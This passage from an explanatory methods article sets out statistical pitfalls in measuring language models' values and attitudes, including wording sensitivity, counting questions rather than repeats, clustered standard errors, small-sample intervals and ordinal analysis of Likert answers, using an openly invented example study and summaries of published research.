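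This does not prove that the forced preferences were meaningless. The midpoint may be a safe reply to a sensitive question. A forced choice may reveal a slight leaning that the midpoint hides, but it may also turn a negligible leaning into a ranking of nations. Either way, the claim that GPT-4o values some nationalities above others needs the qualification "when it has to choose". In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) likewise found that models' answers came closer to those of human cultures when the format did not force a response.

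Asking models to make concrete decisions instead of answering a questionnaire may make results less sensitive to wording. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how much 40 short descriptions of people resemble them. They also gave the models 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on requests for advice on Reddit, each offering four actions that reflected different values. They had five language models revise the instructions for each task, producing five versions. Across these versions, the standard deviation of a value's score averaged 9.3% of its mean on the questionnaire and 2.5% on the multiple-choice questions.

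Several differences between the tasks make this result hard to interpret. There were 375 times as many scenario questions as questionnaire items, so wording effects that varied between questions had far more chance to average out. The questionnaire versions also changed more than the wording. The answer "a little like me" in one version became "somewhat aligned with my approach" in another, and one version told the model to respond as if it were an individual reflecting on its internal state. The percentages also depend on how the scale is numbered, since coding the same six answers from 0 to 5 instead of 1 to 6 would lower the mean and raise the 9.3%. A fairer test would use equal numbers of questions and identical answer labels. As it stands, the study shows that an ordinary revision of a questionnaire's instructions can move its scores noticeably, since 9.3% is nearly 0.4 of a point for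 a value that averages 4 on the six-point scale.

### Which effects cancel in a comparison

A change of wording that moves every model by the same amount does not affect the gap between them. The score of a model in a given wording can be split into three parts:

score = model's average over wordings + effect of the wording on all models + effect on this model alone

When a researcher subtracts B's score from A's, the effect on all models drops out, and the difference between the effects specific to A and B remains. Here are two possible outcomes for a second wording of the invented questionnaire:

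| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Second wording raises both scores by 0.3 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Second wording lowers A by 0.3 and raises B by 0.3 | 3.6 | 3.8 | −0.2 |

Each model's score changes by 0.3 in both outcomes, but the models' order stays the same in the first and reverses in the second. A study of how much rewording changes individual models' scores therefore cannot show how reliable a comparison between models is.

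The Political Compass results of Levy Yeyati and colleagues contain both kinds of effect. They paraphrased the statements by machine-translating them into German and back. The answers to the original and paraphrased English statements correlated at 0.92, but a correlation is unaffected by a shift that all the answers share. On the economic axis, the paraphrase moved four of the five models to the right by between 0.9 and 2.5 points. The 0.9 points common to all four cancel when those models are compared with each other, which leaves a difference of up to 1.6 points between the most and least affected. The widest gap between any two of the five models on the original English quiz is 1.4 points. Some of the 1.6-point difference may be noise, since the researchers collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions with four repeats per statement.

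Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs formed by the five models, depending on the language and axis. These reversals are not independent. By a recount of the published coordinates, all four Spanish reversals on the economic axis involve Mistral Large, which moves from the least left-wing of the five models to the most. Others involve near ties, such as GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which were 0.06 points apart on the English social axis. A count of reversals can therefore make the instability look more widespread than it is.

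The official Spanish and French versions were not the main cause of the shifts. When the researchers replaced them with new machine translations of the English quiz, twelve of the thirteen shifts that had been robust to the choice of statements stayed robust and kept the same direction. The exception was Mistral Large's economic shift in Spanish, the source of those four reversals, which shrank from −1.7 to −1.2 and was no longer robust.

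Other questionnaires carry over better between languages. Huang and colleagues gave the values questionnaire to their ten models in English and in a validated Chinese translation, and each model's scores for the ten values correlated at 0.95 or more between the two versions. Each model therefore ranked its values similarly in both languages, but all of a model's scores could still have shifted together, and the differences between models could have changed.

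### Prompts compared with models

*Clash of Languages* compares the effect of changing the prompt with the effect of changing the model, using free text instead of questionnaire answers. The researchers had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, they collected ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten from neutral prompts. They then scored each neutral passage by where it fell between the same model's passages for and against the position.

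Across all 11 models, 88% of the variance in these scores was among the ten neutral passages from the same combination of model, language and topic. Language, including its interaction with topic, accounted for 62% of the remaining 12%, and topic accounted for 26%. The choice of model, including its interactions, accounted for the other 12% of that remainder, or about 1.4% of the total. Comparing one passage from each of two models would therefore give almost no evidence of which one leans further to one side.

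The ten prompts varied the genre, such as a news article or an editorial, and the aspect of the topic, so they were different assignments rather than paraphrases. A human writer might also lean differently in a news article about policing than in an editorial about rehabilitation. Yet genre, aspect and the choice of a linking word such as "about" or "regarding" together explained only 6% of the variance within a combination. After a correction for sampling noise, even replacing one linking word with another moved the neutral score by 0.163, compared with 0.085 for changing the model and 0.284 for changing the language.

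The effect of this variation on a comparison of models depends on how much of it the models share. If a prompt pushed all 11 models in the same direction, its effect would cancel. The researchers estimate that such shared effects make up at most 45.3% of the variance within a combination, so more than half would remain in the gap between two models.

Three features of the study limit what can be concluded about wording from its 88%. Because the share barely changed at temperature 0, the researchers conclude that it reflects the prompts and not random sampling. But each prompt produced only one text, so greedy decoding may have turned noise between repeats into differences between prompts, just as it can turn it into differences between questions. Several repeats of each prompt at the original temperature would separate that noise from the effects of the prompts. The scoring is also noisy,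 since the scores of single passages correlate at only 0.34 with human ratings. Finally, the researchers set the scale separately for each model, using its own arguments for and against. This removes any slant that runs through all of a model's passages, which may be one reason why the models' share is only 1.4%, so that figure is not an estimate of how much models differ on a questionnaire.

### Noise or a property of the model?

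Some researchers object to treating this variation as noise. *Repertoires, Not Scores* draws on sociologists who describe culture as a repertoire that people use differently in different settings, instead of a fixed set of values. On this view, a model that answers differently in different contexts may be showing cultural competence, and averaging its answers would discard the finding. The paper also concedes that current benchmarks cannot distinguish such adaptation from random sensitivity to the prompt. It proposes a ratio called *persistence*:

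persistence = shift across meaningful contexts / shift across incidental changes

If changing the context shifts the answers no more than paraphrasing the question does, the ratio of the two shifts is about 1, and there is little reason to call the context shift adaptation. A much higher ratio suggests that the context itself affects the answers.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* allows a rough test. Models chose between pairs of countries, for example picking the one with "better vibes", either with no other task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. With Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests (37%), paraphrasing in 3 of 30 (10%) and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%). If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, three or more significant results in 30 would occur by chance about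 one time in five, but 22 in 60 is far more than chance would explain. These counts support the objection for this model and task, but they do not measure the size of the shifts, so they do not give the persistence ratio.

The shifts were also in the same direction for all five models in the study, which favoured the Global South more in the video script and the Global North more when they had no task. A neutral prompt is therefore another context that affects the answers. Because the models moved in the same direction, part of this effect would cancel in a comparison between them. Some of it would remain, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed significantly in 33 of 60 tests and Llama 3.1 8B in only 15.

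The same reasoning can test a single claimed effect. If a language really changes a model's answers, the change should survive a new translation and a paraphrase. Levy Yeyati and colleagues measured how far GPT-3.5's economic score moved from English to each of the other languages, using three versions of the quiz:

| GPT-3.5's economic shift from English | Official versions | Machine translation | Paraphrased versions |
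|---|---|---|---|
| To Spanish | +2.1 | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| To French | +4.8 | +5.6 | +2.6 |

The French shift varies in size but is always large and to the right, so it is reasonable to report it as a property of GPT-3.5 on this quiz. The Spanish shift disappears when the researchers paraphrase the statements. A study with only the official versions would have found both differences between languages, with no way to tell that the Spanish one depends on the wording.

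Whether to average over wordings therefore depends on the claim and on how the versions differ. A claim such as "A is more cautious than B" applies to more than one wording of a question. If several paraphrases would serve equally well, the researcher should average over them and count the variation between them as a source of uncertainty, along with variation between questions and between repeats. If the researcher runs only one paraphrase, that uncertainty remains but can't be seen in the result, and running several and publishing only the most favourable is worse.

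Separate results are better when the versions differ in ways that matter to users, as languages and deployment contexts usually do. An average of English and Spanish scores describes a mixture that few users will encounter, and it changes with the number of versions in each language. Politically loaded terms also call for separate results. *Framing the Narrative* found that contested terms moved models' answers towards the side the terms signal, sometimes far enough to reverse the stance. "Death tax" and "estate tax" refer to the same tax, but a researcher who averages over both mixes a question about the tax with a question about the effect of its name. Separate results still require several paraphrases of the question for each term, because otherwise a difference between the terms could come from other wording in the two sentences.

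Researchers rarely need to report separate scores for each option order or set of labels, because a preference for the letter A doesn't reflect an attitude towards the topic. It is enough to balance the orders and labels and average the results, provided that the researcher checks for a large difference between the orders.

Variation among true paraphrases can also be a finding about a model. Suppose two models both average 3.5, but one stays between 3.4 and 3.6 across paraphrases while the other ranges from 2 to 5. If there are enough repeats to rule out sampling noise, a researcher can report that the first model answers more consistently, which the averages don't show. This difference is not evidence that either model is more cautious.

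## The number of questions and how they are counted

Averaging over repeats and wordings removes much of the noise in a model's answer to one statement, but not the noise from the choice of statements. The researcher in the invented study wrote 12 statements about caution and could have written 12 others, which would have given a different gap between models A and B.

The size of this effect depends on how much the gap varies from one statement to the next. Suppose that the researcher averages the five repeats, subtracts B's average from A's on each statement, and gets these 12 gaps (again invented):

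2.0, 1.6, 1.6, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.2, 0.0, −0.4, −0.8, −1.0, −1.4

Model A is more cautious on seven statements, model B on four, and they tie on one. The average gap is still 0.4, but the gaps vary so much that the average could easily be zero on another dozen statements.

### From 60 answers to 12 gaps

The standard error of a mean is:

SE = s / √n

The standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the values and n is the number of independent values. The pooled calculation used n = 60 for each model and gave a standard error of 0.18, but for a claim about caution in general, n is 12.

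When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends a *paired comparison*, which works with the gap on each question instead of the two overall averages:

d = A's average on the question − B's average on the question

SE_paired = (standard deviation of the n values of d) / √n

The 12 gaps have a standard deviation of about 1.13, so the standard error is 1.13 / √12 ≈ 0.33, nearly twice the pooled figure. A standard deviation estimated from so few gaps is uncertain, so the usual remedy is to replace the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from the t distribution, 2.20 for 12 gaps (11 degrees of freedom). The 95% interval then runs from about −0.3 to 1.1, and the P value rises from 0.03 to about 0.25.

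So the study does not establish which model is more cautious. It also does not show that they are equally cautious, since the interval includes a one-point lead for A.

### More repeats of the same 12 questions

A researcher who gets this result may be tempted to run more repeats, since they are cheap and new statements take work. Suppose that repeated answers to one question have a variance of 0.3 in each model. With five repeats, they contribute 2 × 0.3 / 5 = 0.12 to the variance of the gaps, which is 1.28 in total. The other 1.16 comes from differences between statements. With n questions and K repeats, Miller's formula for one model's average carries over to the gap:

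SE_paired = √((1.16 + 0.6 / K) / n)

| Questions × repeats | Answers per model | Standard error, all answers pooled | Standard error, question as the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 1 | 12 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 12 × 5 | 60 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 12 × 100 | 1,200 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| 60 × 1 | 60 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Going from five repeats to a hundred barely changes the correct standard error. Even endless repeats would only lower it to 0.31, because the researcher would know the gap on each statement exactly but still have only 12 statements. Presenting 60 different statements once each takes as many calls as the original study and halves the standard error.

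The pooled standard error shrinks as if every repeat were a new question. If the true gap over all such questions were zero, the pooled test on 12 questions with five repeats would still find a significant difference about 27% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. More repeats make the problem worse, and with a hundred the false-alarm rate would be about 80%.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to psychological research with language models, warns against treating repeated completions as independent participants. Repeats in fresh conversations may well be independent draws from one model's distribution of answers to one question, but they are not like answers from different people.

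### A mistake with a long history

Psychologists of language worked through the same problem half a century ago. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that Edmund Coleman proposed in 1964 and Herbert Clark made famous in 1973. An experimenter who wants to show that nouns score higher than verbs on some measure picks a few of each at random, tests them on many participants and gets a significant result. A second experimenter uses different words and participants and finds a significant difference in the opposite direction. Both results may be correct for the words tested. Clark called the mistake of generalizing from those words to all nouns and verbs the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". A *fixed* effect stays the same in every study a researcher might have run, while a *random* effect changes with the sample.

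The invented study has the same weakness, with questionnaire statements in place of the words and repeats in place of the participants. Attitude research on people has it too. According to *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), measures of implicit attitudes use pictures of particular Black and white people to represent whole groups, yet researchers seldom account for the choice of pictures in their analyses.

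The error can be very large. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated several tests for experiments with words, and in extreme cases two of the tests produced at least ten times as many false positives as intended. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, simulated brain-imaging experiments in which responses varied moderately between stimuli. Treating the stimuli as a sample reduced the standardized effect by 17% on average with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, but by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. More participants made the usual analysis more misleading, just as more repeats do in a study of models.

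A recent example from language-model research is GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics questions, made by changing the names and numbers. The original study tested 25 models, found consistently lower scores on the variants, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran 20 of the models with an analysis that allowed each original question its own difficulty. It estimated uncertainty by resampling whole questions with all their variants, rather than single answers. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change.

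That does not prove that the other 12 models did equally well on the variants, since a real drop can fall short of statistical significance. The consistency across models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models answered variants of the same 100 questions, and a quirk of those questions could have lowered many of their scores at once.

A standard error measures only the noise from drawing statements at random, and researchers rarely draw them that way. If a researcher happens to write statements that suit model A, the interval will not reflect the bias, however many statements there are. A questionnaire would come closer to the random sample that the formula assumes if several people wrote statements independently and the researcher then drew at random from the combined pool.

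### When pairing helps

Pairing makes a comparison more precise when the two models agree about which statements deserve agreement. Suppose that both strongly agree that an assistant should ask before it deletes a file, and both reject the idea that it should refuse every medical question. The difference between these statements raises the spread of each model's answers, but it cancels when the researcher subtracts one model's answer from the other's. The two standard errors are related as follows, where r is the correlation between the models' question averages:

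SE_paired² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B

In the invented study, suppose that each model's 12 question averages have a standard deviation of 0.9. The spread of the gaps then depends on r alone:

| Correlation between the models | Standard deviation of the gaps | Standard error | 95% interval for a gap of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.26 | −0.17 to 0.97 |
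| 0.2 (the example) | 1.13 | 0.33 | −0.32 to 1.12 |
| 0 | 1.27 | 0.37 | −0.41 to 1.21 |
| −0.3 | 1.45 | 0.42 | −0.52 to 1.32 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the same gap of 0.4 on the same 12 statements would have been just large enough to be significant. With a correlation of 0.2, pairing reduces the standard error only from 0.37 to 0.33.

When both models' scores are equally spread out, pairing reduces the variance by the fraction r, the correlation between their scores. Miller's worked example has a correlation of 0.5 but gives a reduction of one third, from 1/6 to 1/9. This looks like a mistake, because the paper's formula gives 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, a reduction of one half.

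Miller calls pairing a "free" gain because models' scores on right-or-wrong tests are usually positively correlated, even for unrelated models, since a hard problem tends to be hard for every model. Responses to attitude statements may not be positively correlated. If one model is cautious about deleting files and relaxed about medical advice, while another is the reverse, a questionnaire that mixes the two topics can produce a correlation near zero or below it. When the correlation is negative, the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one, but it is still the right one to use because the unpaired formula understates the noise.

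Even when the two models' answers are paired, the repeats have to be averaged within each question first. A researcher might instead match A's first answer to each statement with B's first answer, the second with the second, and so on, to get 60 gaps. Treating these as independent gives a standard error of about 0.17, which is even smaller than the unpaired pooled figure. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends analysing differences item by item, so that the conclusion rests on the number of independent items.

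### Questions that resemble each other

Even counting questions can overstate the evidence, because some questions are near-copies of others. A *cluster* is a group of answers that resemble each other, such as repeats of one question, translations of one question, or several questions about one text. The *clustered standard error* allows for this:

SE_clustered = (1 / N) × √(sum over clusters of D²)

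N is the total number of values, and D is the sum of the deviations from the overall mean within one cluster. The clustered standard error is the square root of the sum of D² over all clusters, divided by N. If the deviations in a cluster are unrelated, they largely cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they all have the same sign, they add up, and the cluster counts for little more than one observation. In a comparison of two models, the values are the differences between the models.

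The formula gives 0.31 for the invented study when each question is treated as a cluster of five repeats. The paired calculation gave 0.33 because it divides by 11 instead of 12. The difference grows with fewer clusters, so the validity-guided workflow recommends a finite-sample correction.

Miller measured the effect of clustering on three benchmarks using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests with several questions per passage, and MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each. The last column of the table converts Miller's ratios into the number of independent questions that would give the same precision:

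| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered / ordinary standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the same effect by keeping the number of problems fixed and varying how many sources they came from. The problems came from GSM-Symbolic and its harder versions, where each *template* generates many variants of one question. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer them, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from different numbers of templates:

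| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of the score (percentage points) | How often the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, so an evaluator could not have told from it that the score had become more than three times as noisy. With ten templates, the interval excluded the true score about half the time.

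A standard formula from survey sampling explains most of this. If each source supplies m problems whose results correlate at ρ, the variance grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates. With ten problems per template, this makes the variance 7.7 times as large and the standard deviation 2.8 times as large. The measured ratio of standard deviations was higher, about 3.5, because the 100-template sets included so much of the available pool that they varied less than the formula assumes. When ρ is this high, going from five problems per template to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

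A shared source does not always matter this much. Qiu also studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, where the correlation within a repository was only about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of the whole set raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

Miller's and Qiu's measurements all come from capability tests, so their ratios do not apply to questionnaires, although the same mechanism does. Questionnaires often contain several statements on one theme, such as "An assistant should ask before it deletes a file", "An assistant should confirm before it removes data" and "An assistant should never erase a document without permission". A model that agrees with one will probably agree with the other two.

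Suppose the invented questionnaire has four themes with three such statements each, and the gaps within a theme correlate at 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the 12 statements provide about as much information as six independent ones. The standard error grows from 0.33 to about 0.46. With only four clusters, one per theme, the t multiplier is 3.18, and the interval runs from about −1.1 to 1.9, which is too wide to be useful.

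Test designers have a reason to include near-copies of a statement, because statements that get similar answers make a scale look reliable. Several near-copies about deleting files do measure a model's attitude to deleting files more precisely, but they add little support for a claim about its caution in general.

One remedy is to cluster the statements by whatever they share and analyse the data at that level. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of whether models share human illusions about time, used 6,684 scenarios generated from 115 templates. It clustered the standard errors by template and used t multipliers for the illusions with few templates. Another remedy is a *mixed model*, a regression that separately estimates how much the results vary between questions and within them. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes one for ratings of 100 statements, in which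 the ten runs of each repeated statement are nested within that statement instead of counting as new ones.

These methods need enough clusters. When Qiu resampled whole templates from the evaluated problems, the resulting intervals contained the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates, but only 85% with 10. On SWE-bench, this coverage fell to 53% with two repositories and to zero with one, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ. Qiu then estimated the correlation from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same tasks, and widened the ordinary interval accordingly. This raised coverage to 93–98% for scores based on a model's average success rate. A researcher with a four-theme questionnaire could try the same with other models' answers, though the correlation may differ from model to model.

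Themes are not always clusters, however. In a further test on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, Qiu grouped problems by subject and difficulty. When each draw took all its problems from a few groups, the scores varied far more than ordinary intervals allowed for. When Qiu kept the mix of groups fixed, the ordinary intervals were sufficient, with 99% coverage. By the same logic, the differences between the four themes are sampling noise if the themes are only examples of what caution could involve, but not if the researcher defines caution as exactly these four and any new version of the questionnaire would cover them all equally.

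### Intervals for small samples

A confidence interval can be wrong even when its standard error is right. The multiplier 1.96 comes from the *central limit theorem*, by which the average of many independent values approximately follows a normal distribution. Miller recommends such intervals for evaluations with many questions and considers resampling methods unnecessary in ordinary cases.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) argue that normal confidence intervals are unreliable below a few hundred data points. They simulated yes-or-no results for models with known true scores, using 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true score. The 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which are built by resampling the observed data thousands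 of times, also contained the true score too rarely. So did the clustered and paired versions of the normal interval when samples were small.

Results near the end of a scale show the problem most clearly. Suppose that the researcher records only whether model A agrees, and it agrees with all 12 statements. The normal interval then runs from 100% to 100%, as if there were no doubt about the thirteenth statement. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single model:

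- The *Wilson interval* works out which true rates are compatible with the data, using the spread that each of those rates would produce. For 12 out of 12, it runs from 76% to 100%.
- A *Bayesian credible interval* starts from a prior distribution, here one in which every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and updates it with the data. For 12 out of 12, it runs from 75% to 99.8%.

They recommend Bayesian models that include the pairing when comparing AI models and the clusters when questions are clustered, and they supply short programs for both.

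The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues favour the Bayesian methods somewhat. In the main experiments, the true scores came from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method uses as its prior, so its average coverage is correct almost by construction. When the researchers drew true scores from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but their coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal intervals. The Wilson interval uses no prior and also performed well, so the case against the normal interval does not depend on accepting Bayesian statistics.

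Bowyer and colleagues' dispute with Miller is narrower than their paper's title suggests. They accept normal intervals for benchmarks of about 1,000 questions, the number Miller's planning example calls for, and they reject a fixed threshold for the number of questions. They also do not dispute that repeats don't count as new questions or that comparisons should be paired. But their warning against normal intervals for small benchmarks clearly applies to a study with 12 questions.

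The invented study does not necessarily need a Bayesian model, because Bowyer and colleagues simulated only yes-or-no data, whereas a gap between averages of five answers on a five-point scale can take many values. If such gaps roughly follow a bell curve, the t interval is accurate even for 12 of them, while the normal interval would contain the true gap about 92% of the time. For yes-or-no results, Bowyer and colleagues found that t intervals had better coverage than normal ones but became uselessly wide in very small samples. A t interval can also be inaccurate on a five-point scale if most of the gaps are zero and one or two are very large, but a researcher can check for this by looking at the list of 12 gaps.

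### When the questionnaire is the whole target

For a claim about only the questions asked, the standard error includes just the noise from repeats:

SE_fixed = (1 / n) × √(sum over questions of (A's repeat variance + B's repeat variance) / K)

To get the standard error of the average gap, we add up the variance that remains in each question's gap after averaging the K repeats, take the square root, and divide by the number of questions. In the invented study, this gives √(0.12 / 12) = 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.6. Model A does agree more than model B with these 12 statements, on average and as worded, but the same data are too weak to show that A is more cautious in general.

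Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 models on fixed benchmarks and found that the usual standard error, the spread across questions divided by √n, is too large for such a claim.

To tell which claim a researcher is making, Westfall and colleagues imagine two titles for one study. The first reports that a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the second that it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second, which requires an analysis that treats the words as a sample. For the invented study, the equivalent of the first title would be a headline that listed all 12 statements. A researcher who would not publish that headline is making a claim about caution, and the standard error should be 0.33.

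Some studies pass this test. For example, a company may have 12 written rules for its assistant and want to know which of two models endorses them more. Someone who gives the same questionnaire to each new version of a model may care only whether the score on it has changed.

The same reasoning applies to the models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats questions and prompts as random but models as fixed, because researchers usually choose particular models. This works for comparing model A with model B. But a claim that Chinese models are more cautious than American ones generalizes from the tested models to two larger groups, so the number of models tested from each group also limits the evidence, however many questions they answer.

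In a middle case, a study asks only some of the questions from a fixed list. If it draws n of the list's N questions at random, the part of the standard error that comes from the choice of questions is multiplied by √(1 − n / N). Asking a random 12 of the 62 Political Compass statements leaves 90% of that part, asking 50 leaves 44%, and asking all 62 leaves none.

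## Turning agree-disagree answers into scores

Models A and B chose among "strongly disagree", "disagree", "neutral", "agree" and "strongly agree", an ordered set of answers known as a *Likert scale*. To calculate the gap between the models, the researcher coded these answers from 1 to 5, averaged the codes for each model and subtracted one average from the other. If this coding distorts the comparison, adding statements and repeats will only make the estimate of the distorted gap more precise.

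### What the codes 1 to 5 assume

Averaging the codes treats every step on the scale as equally large. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) point out that respondents may not see the steps that way. For example, they may see "completely disagree" as very close to "moderately disagree" but "moderately disagree" as far from "moderately agree".

Suppose model A always answers 4 ("agree"), while model B answers 3 half the time and 5 ("strongly agree") the other half. Both average 4. If the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" were twice as large as the others, the right codes would be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and B would average 4.5 while A still averaged 4. We can't tell from the answers alone which codes are right. Syiem and Velloso (2026) note in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that even the codes 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would preserve all the information in such data, because that information is only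 the order of the response options.

The coding also assumes that "agree" stands for the same strength of view in both models. This kind of assumption often fails when language models grade other models' work. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) describe lenient and strict AI judges that give different scores to work of the same quality. Their statistical model estimates each judge's severity and does not assume equal steps. When several judges rate the same work, researchers can distinguish a lenient judge from a good answer. In an attitude questionnaire, each model reports only its own view, so a high score could come from a strong view or from a habit of giving high scores.

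### A hidden position and four thresholds

A *cumulative link model* drops the assumption of equal steps. It treats each answer as a rough reading of a hidden position on a continuous line. Four thresholds cut the line into five stretches, one for each answer. The hidden position varies from answer to answer around a mean μ with a spread (standard deviation) σ, and the probability of answer k is the share of positions that fall between two neighbouring thresholds:

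P(answer = k) = F((τ_k − μ) / σ) − F((τ_{k−1} − μ) / σ)

Here τ_k is the upper threshold of answer k and τ_{k−1} is its lower one. The lowest answer has no lower threshold and the highest has no upper one. F is a cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of values below a point. If F is the normal distribution, the model is called an *ordered probit* model. In Bürkner and Vuorre's example, an answer covers the range from −1 to 1, the hidden mean is 0 and the spread is 1. Since 84% of positions lie below 1 and 16% lie below −1, the answer has a probability of 68%.

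The analysis estimates the thresholds from the data, so the steps can be unequal. The hidden line has no natural unit, so the researcher has to fix a reference, for example by setting model A's mean to 0 and its spread to 1. The analysis then estimates how far B's mean lies from A's in units of A's spread. A cumulative link *mixed* model treats repeats of one question as a cluster by adding an effect for each question.

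The analysis still uses one set of thresholds for both models. If B needs a stronger view than A before it answers "agree", this difference will appear as a lower hidden mean for B.

### Equal positions, different averages

Suppose the thresholds are evenly spaced at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and A and B both have a hidden mean of 1. A's positions have a spread of 1 and B's have a spread of 2. In the last row of the table, B's hidden mean is 1.2 instead. All these numbers are invented, and the shares are rounded.

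| | Hidden mean | Hidden spread | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 1 | 1% | 6% | 24% | 38% | 31% | 3.93 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 2 | 11% | 12% | 17% | 20% | 40% | 3.67 |
| Model B, more cautious | 1.2 | 2 | 9% | 11% | 17% | 20% | 44% | 3.79 |

Model A scores 0.26 higher than model B although their hidden means are equal. When B is the more cautious model, A still scores 0.14 higher, so ranking the two by average score gives the wrong order.

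The false gap arises because the scale stops at 5. B's wide spread produces some very strong agreement, but every position above 1.5 counts as 5, however far above it lies. B's low positions can still count as 2 or 1, so they lower the average more than the high ones can raise it. If both hidden means were 0, in the middle of the scale, the two effects would cancel and both models would average 3. A smaller difference in spread produces a smaller false gap. With a spread of 1.5 instead of 2, B would average 3.79 and the gap would be 0.13.

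More data makes the false gap look more convincing. An ordinary test would find a significant difference between the first two rows about 23% of the time with 60 independent answers from each model, and about 94% of the time with 500.

The primary source on these errors is Liddell and Kruschke's *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018). "Metric" models are methods such as the t test, which treat the codes as measurements with equal steps. Liddell and Kruschke looked up every article that mentioned "Likert" in three leading psychology journals. All those that analysed ordered data, 68 according to the lecture slides *Ordinal Models*, had used metric models. Liddell and Kruschke demonstrated false alarms, missed differences and reversals, and found the same problems in tests of interactions and trends. A graph in the paper plots the average score against the hidden mean and spread,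 with pairs of groups that illustrate each error. In the invented example, if B's hidden mean were about 1.43, its average would equal A's 3.93, and a researcher would miss the difference between their hidden means.

Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered probit models, but the simplest version would not solve the problem in this example. It fixes the spread at the same value for both AI models, so it would still place B slightly below A. The researcher has to let the spreads differ.

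Rank tests are a common alternative, but the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is used for paired comparisons, subtracts one score from the other before ranking the differences. Syiem and Velloso point out that this subtraction assumes equal steps between answer options. In the 94 papers they reviewed from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, the signed-rank test was still the most common pairwise test, with 61 uses, while cumulative link models appeared only ten times.

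### Whether averaging many statements helps

Rensis Likert, who devised the scale, recommended adding up or averaging the answers to several statements. Syiem and Velloso describe a nearly century-long dispute over this practice. Researchers largely agree that metric models are unsuitable for a single statement. For averages over many statements, some argue that the usual tests are robust enough, while others reply that averaging cannot create equal steps. Liddell and Kruschke take the second view and report that averaging does not even reduce the errors.

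Part of the disagreement comes from people addressing different problems. Averaging over 12 statements usually brings the scores closer to a bell curve, which helps the t test, but it doesn't remove an error that goes in the same direction on every statement. If A and B had the hidden positions in the table's first two rows on all 12 statements, their averages would still be 3.93 and 3.67. If both leaned towards caution on six statements and equally far away from it on the other six, the errors would cancel and both would average 3. Averaging is therefore safest when each model's positions fall on both sides of the midpoint, and least safe when the models lean the same way on every statement.

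In the invented study the standard error of the gap was 0.33, so a distortion of 0.26 would be smaller than the noise from the choice of statements. In a study with 200 statements, that noise would be smaller and the distortion could be the main source of error.

A practical approach is to check whether the data are of the kind that causes trouble. Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, did this in a study of people, not AI models. In it, 216 viewers, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, gave 4,832 ratings of television captions on a seven-point scale. The researchers used a linear mixed model and justified it in two ways:

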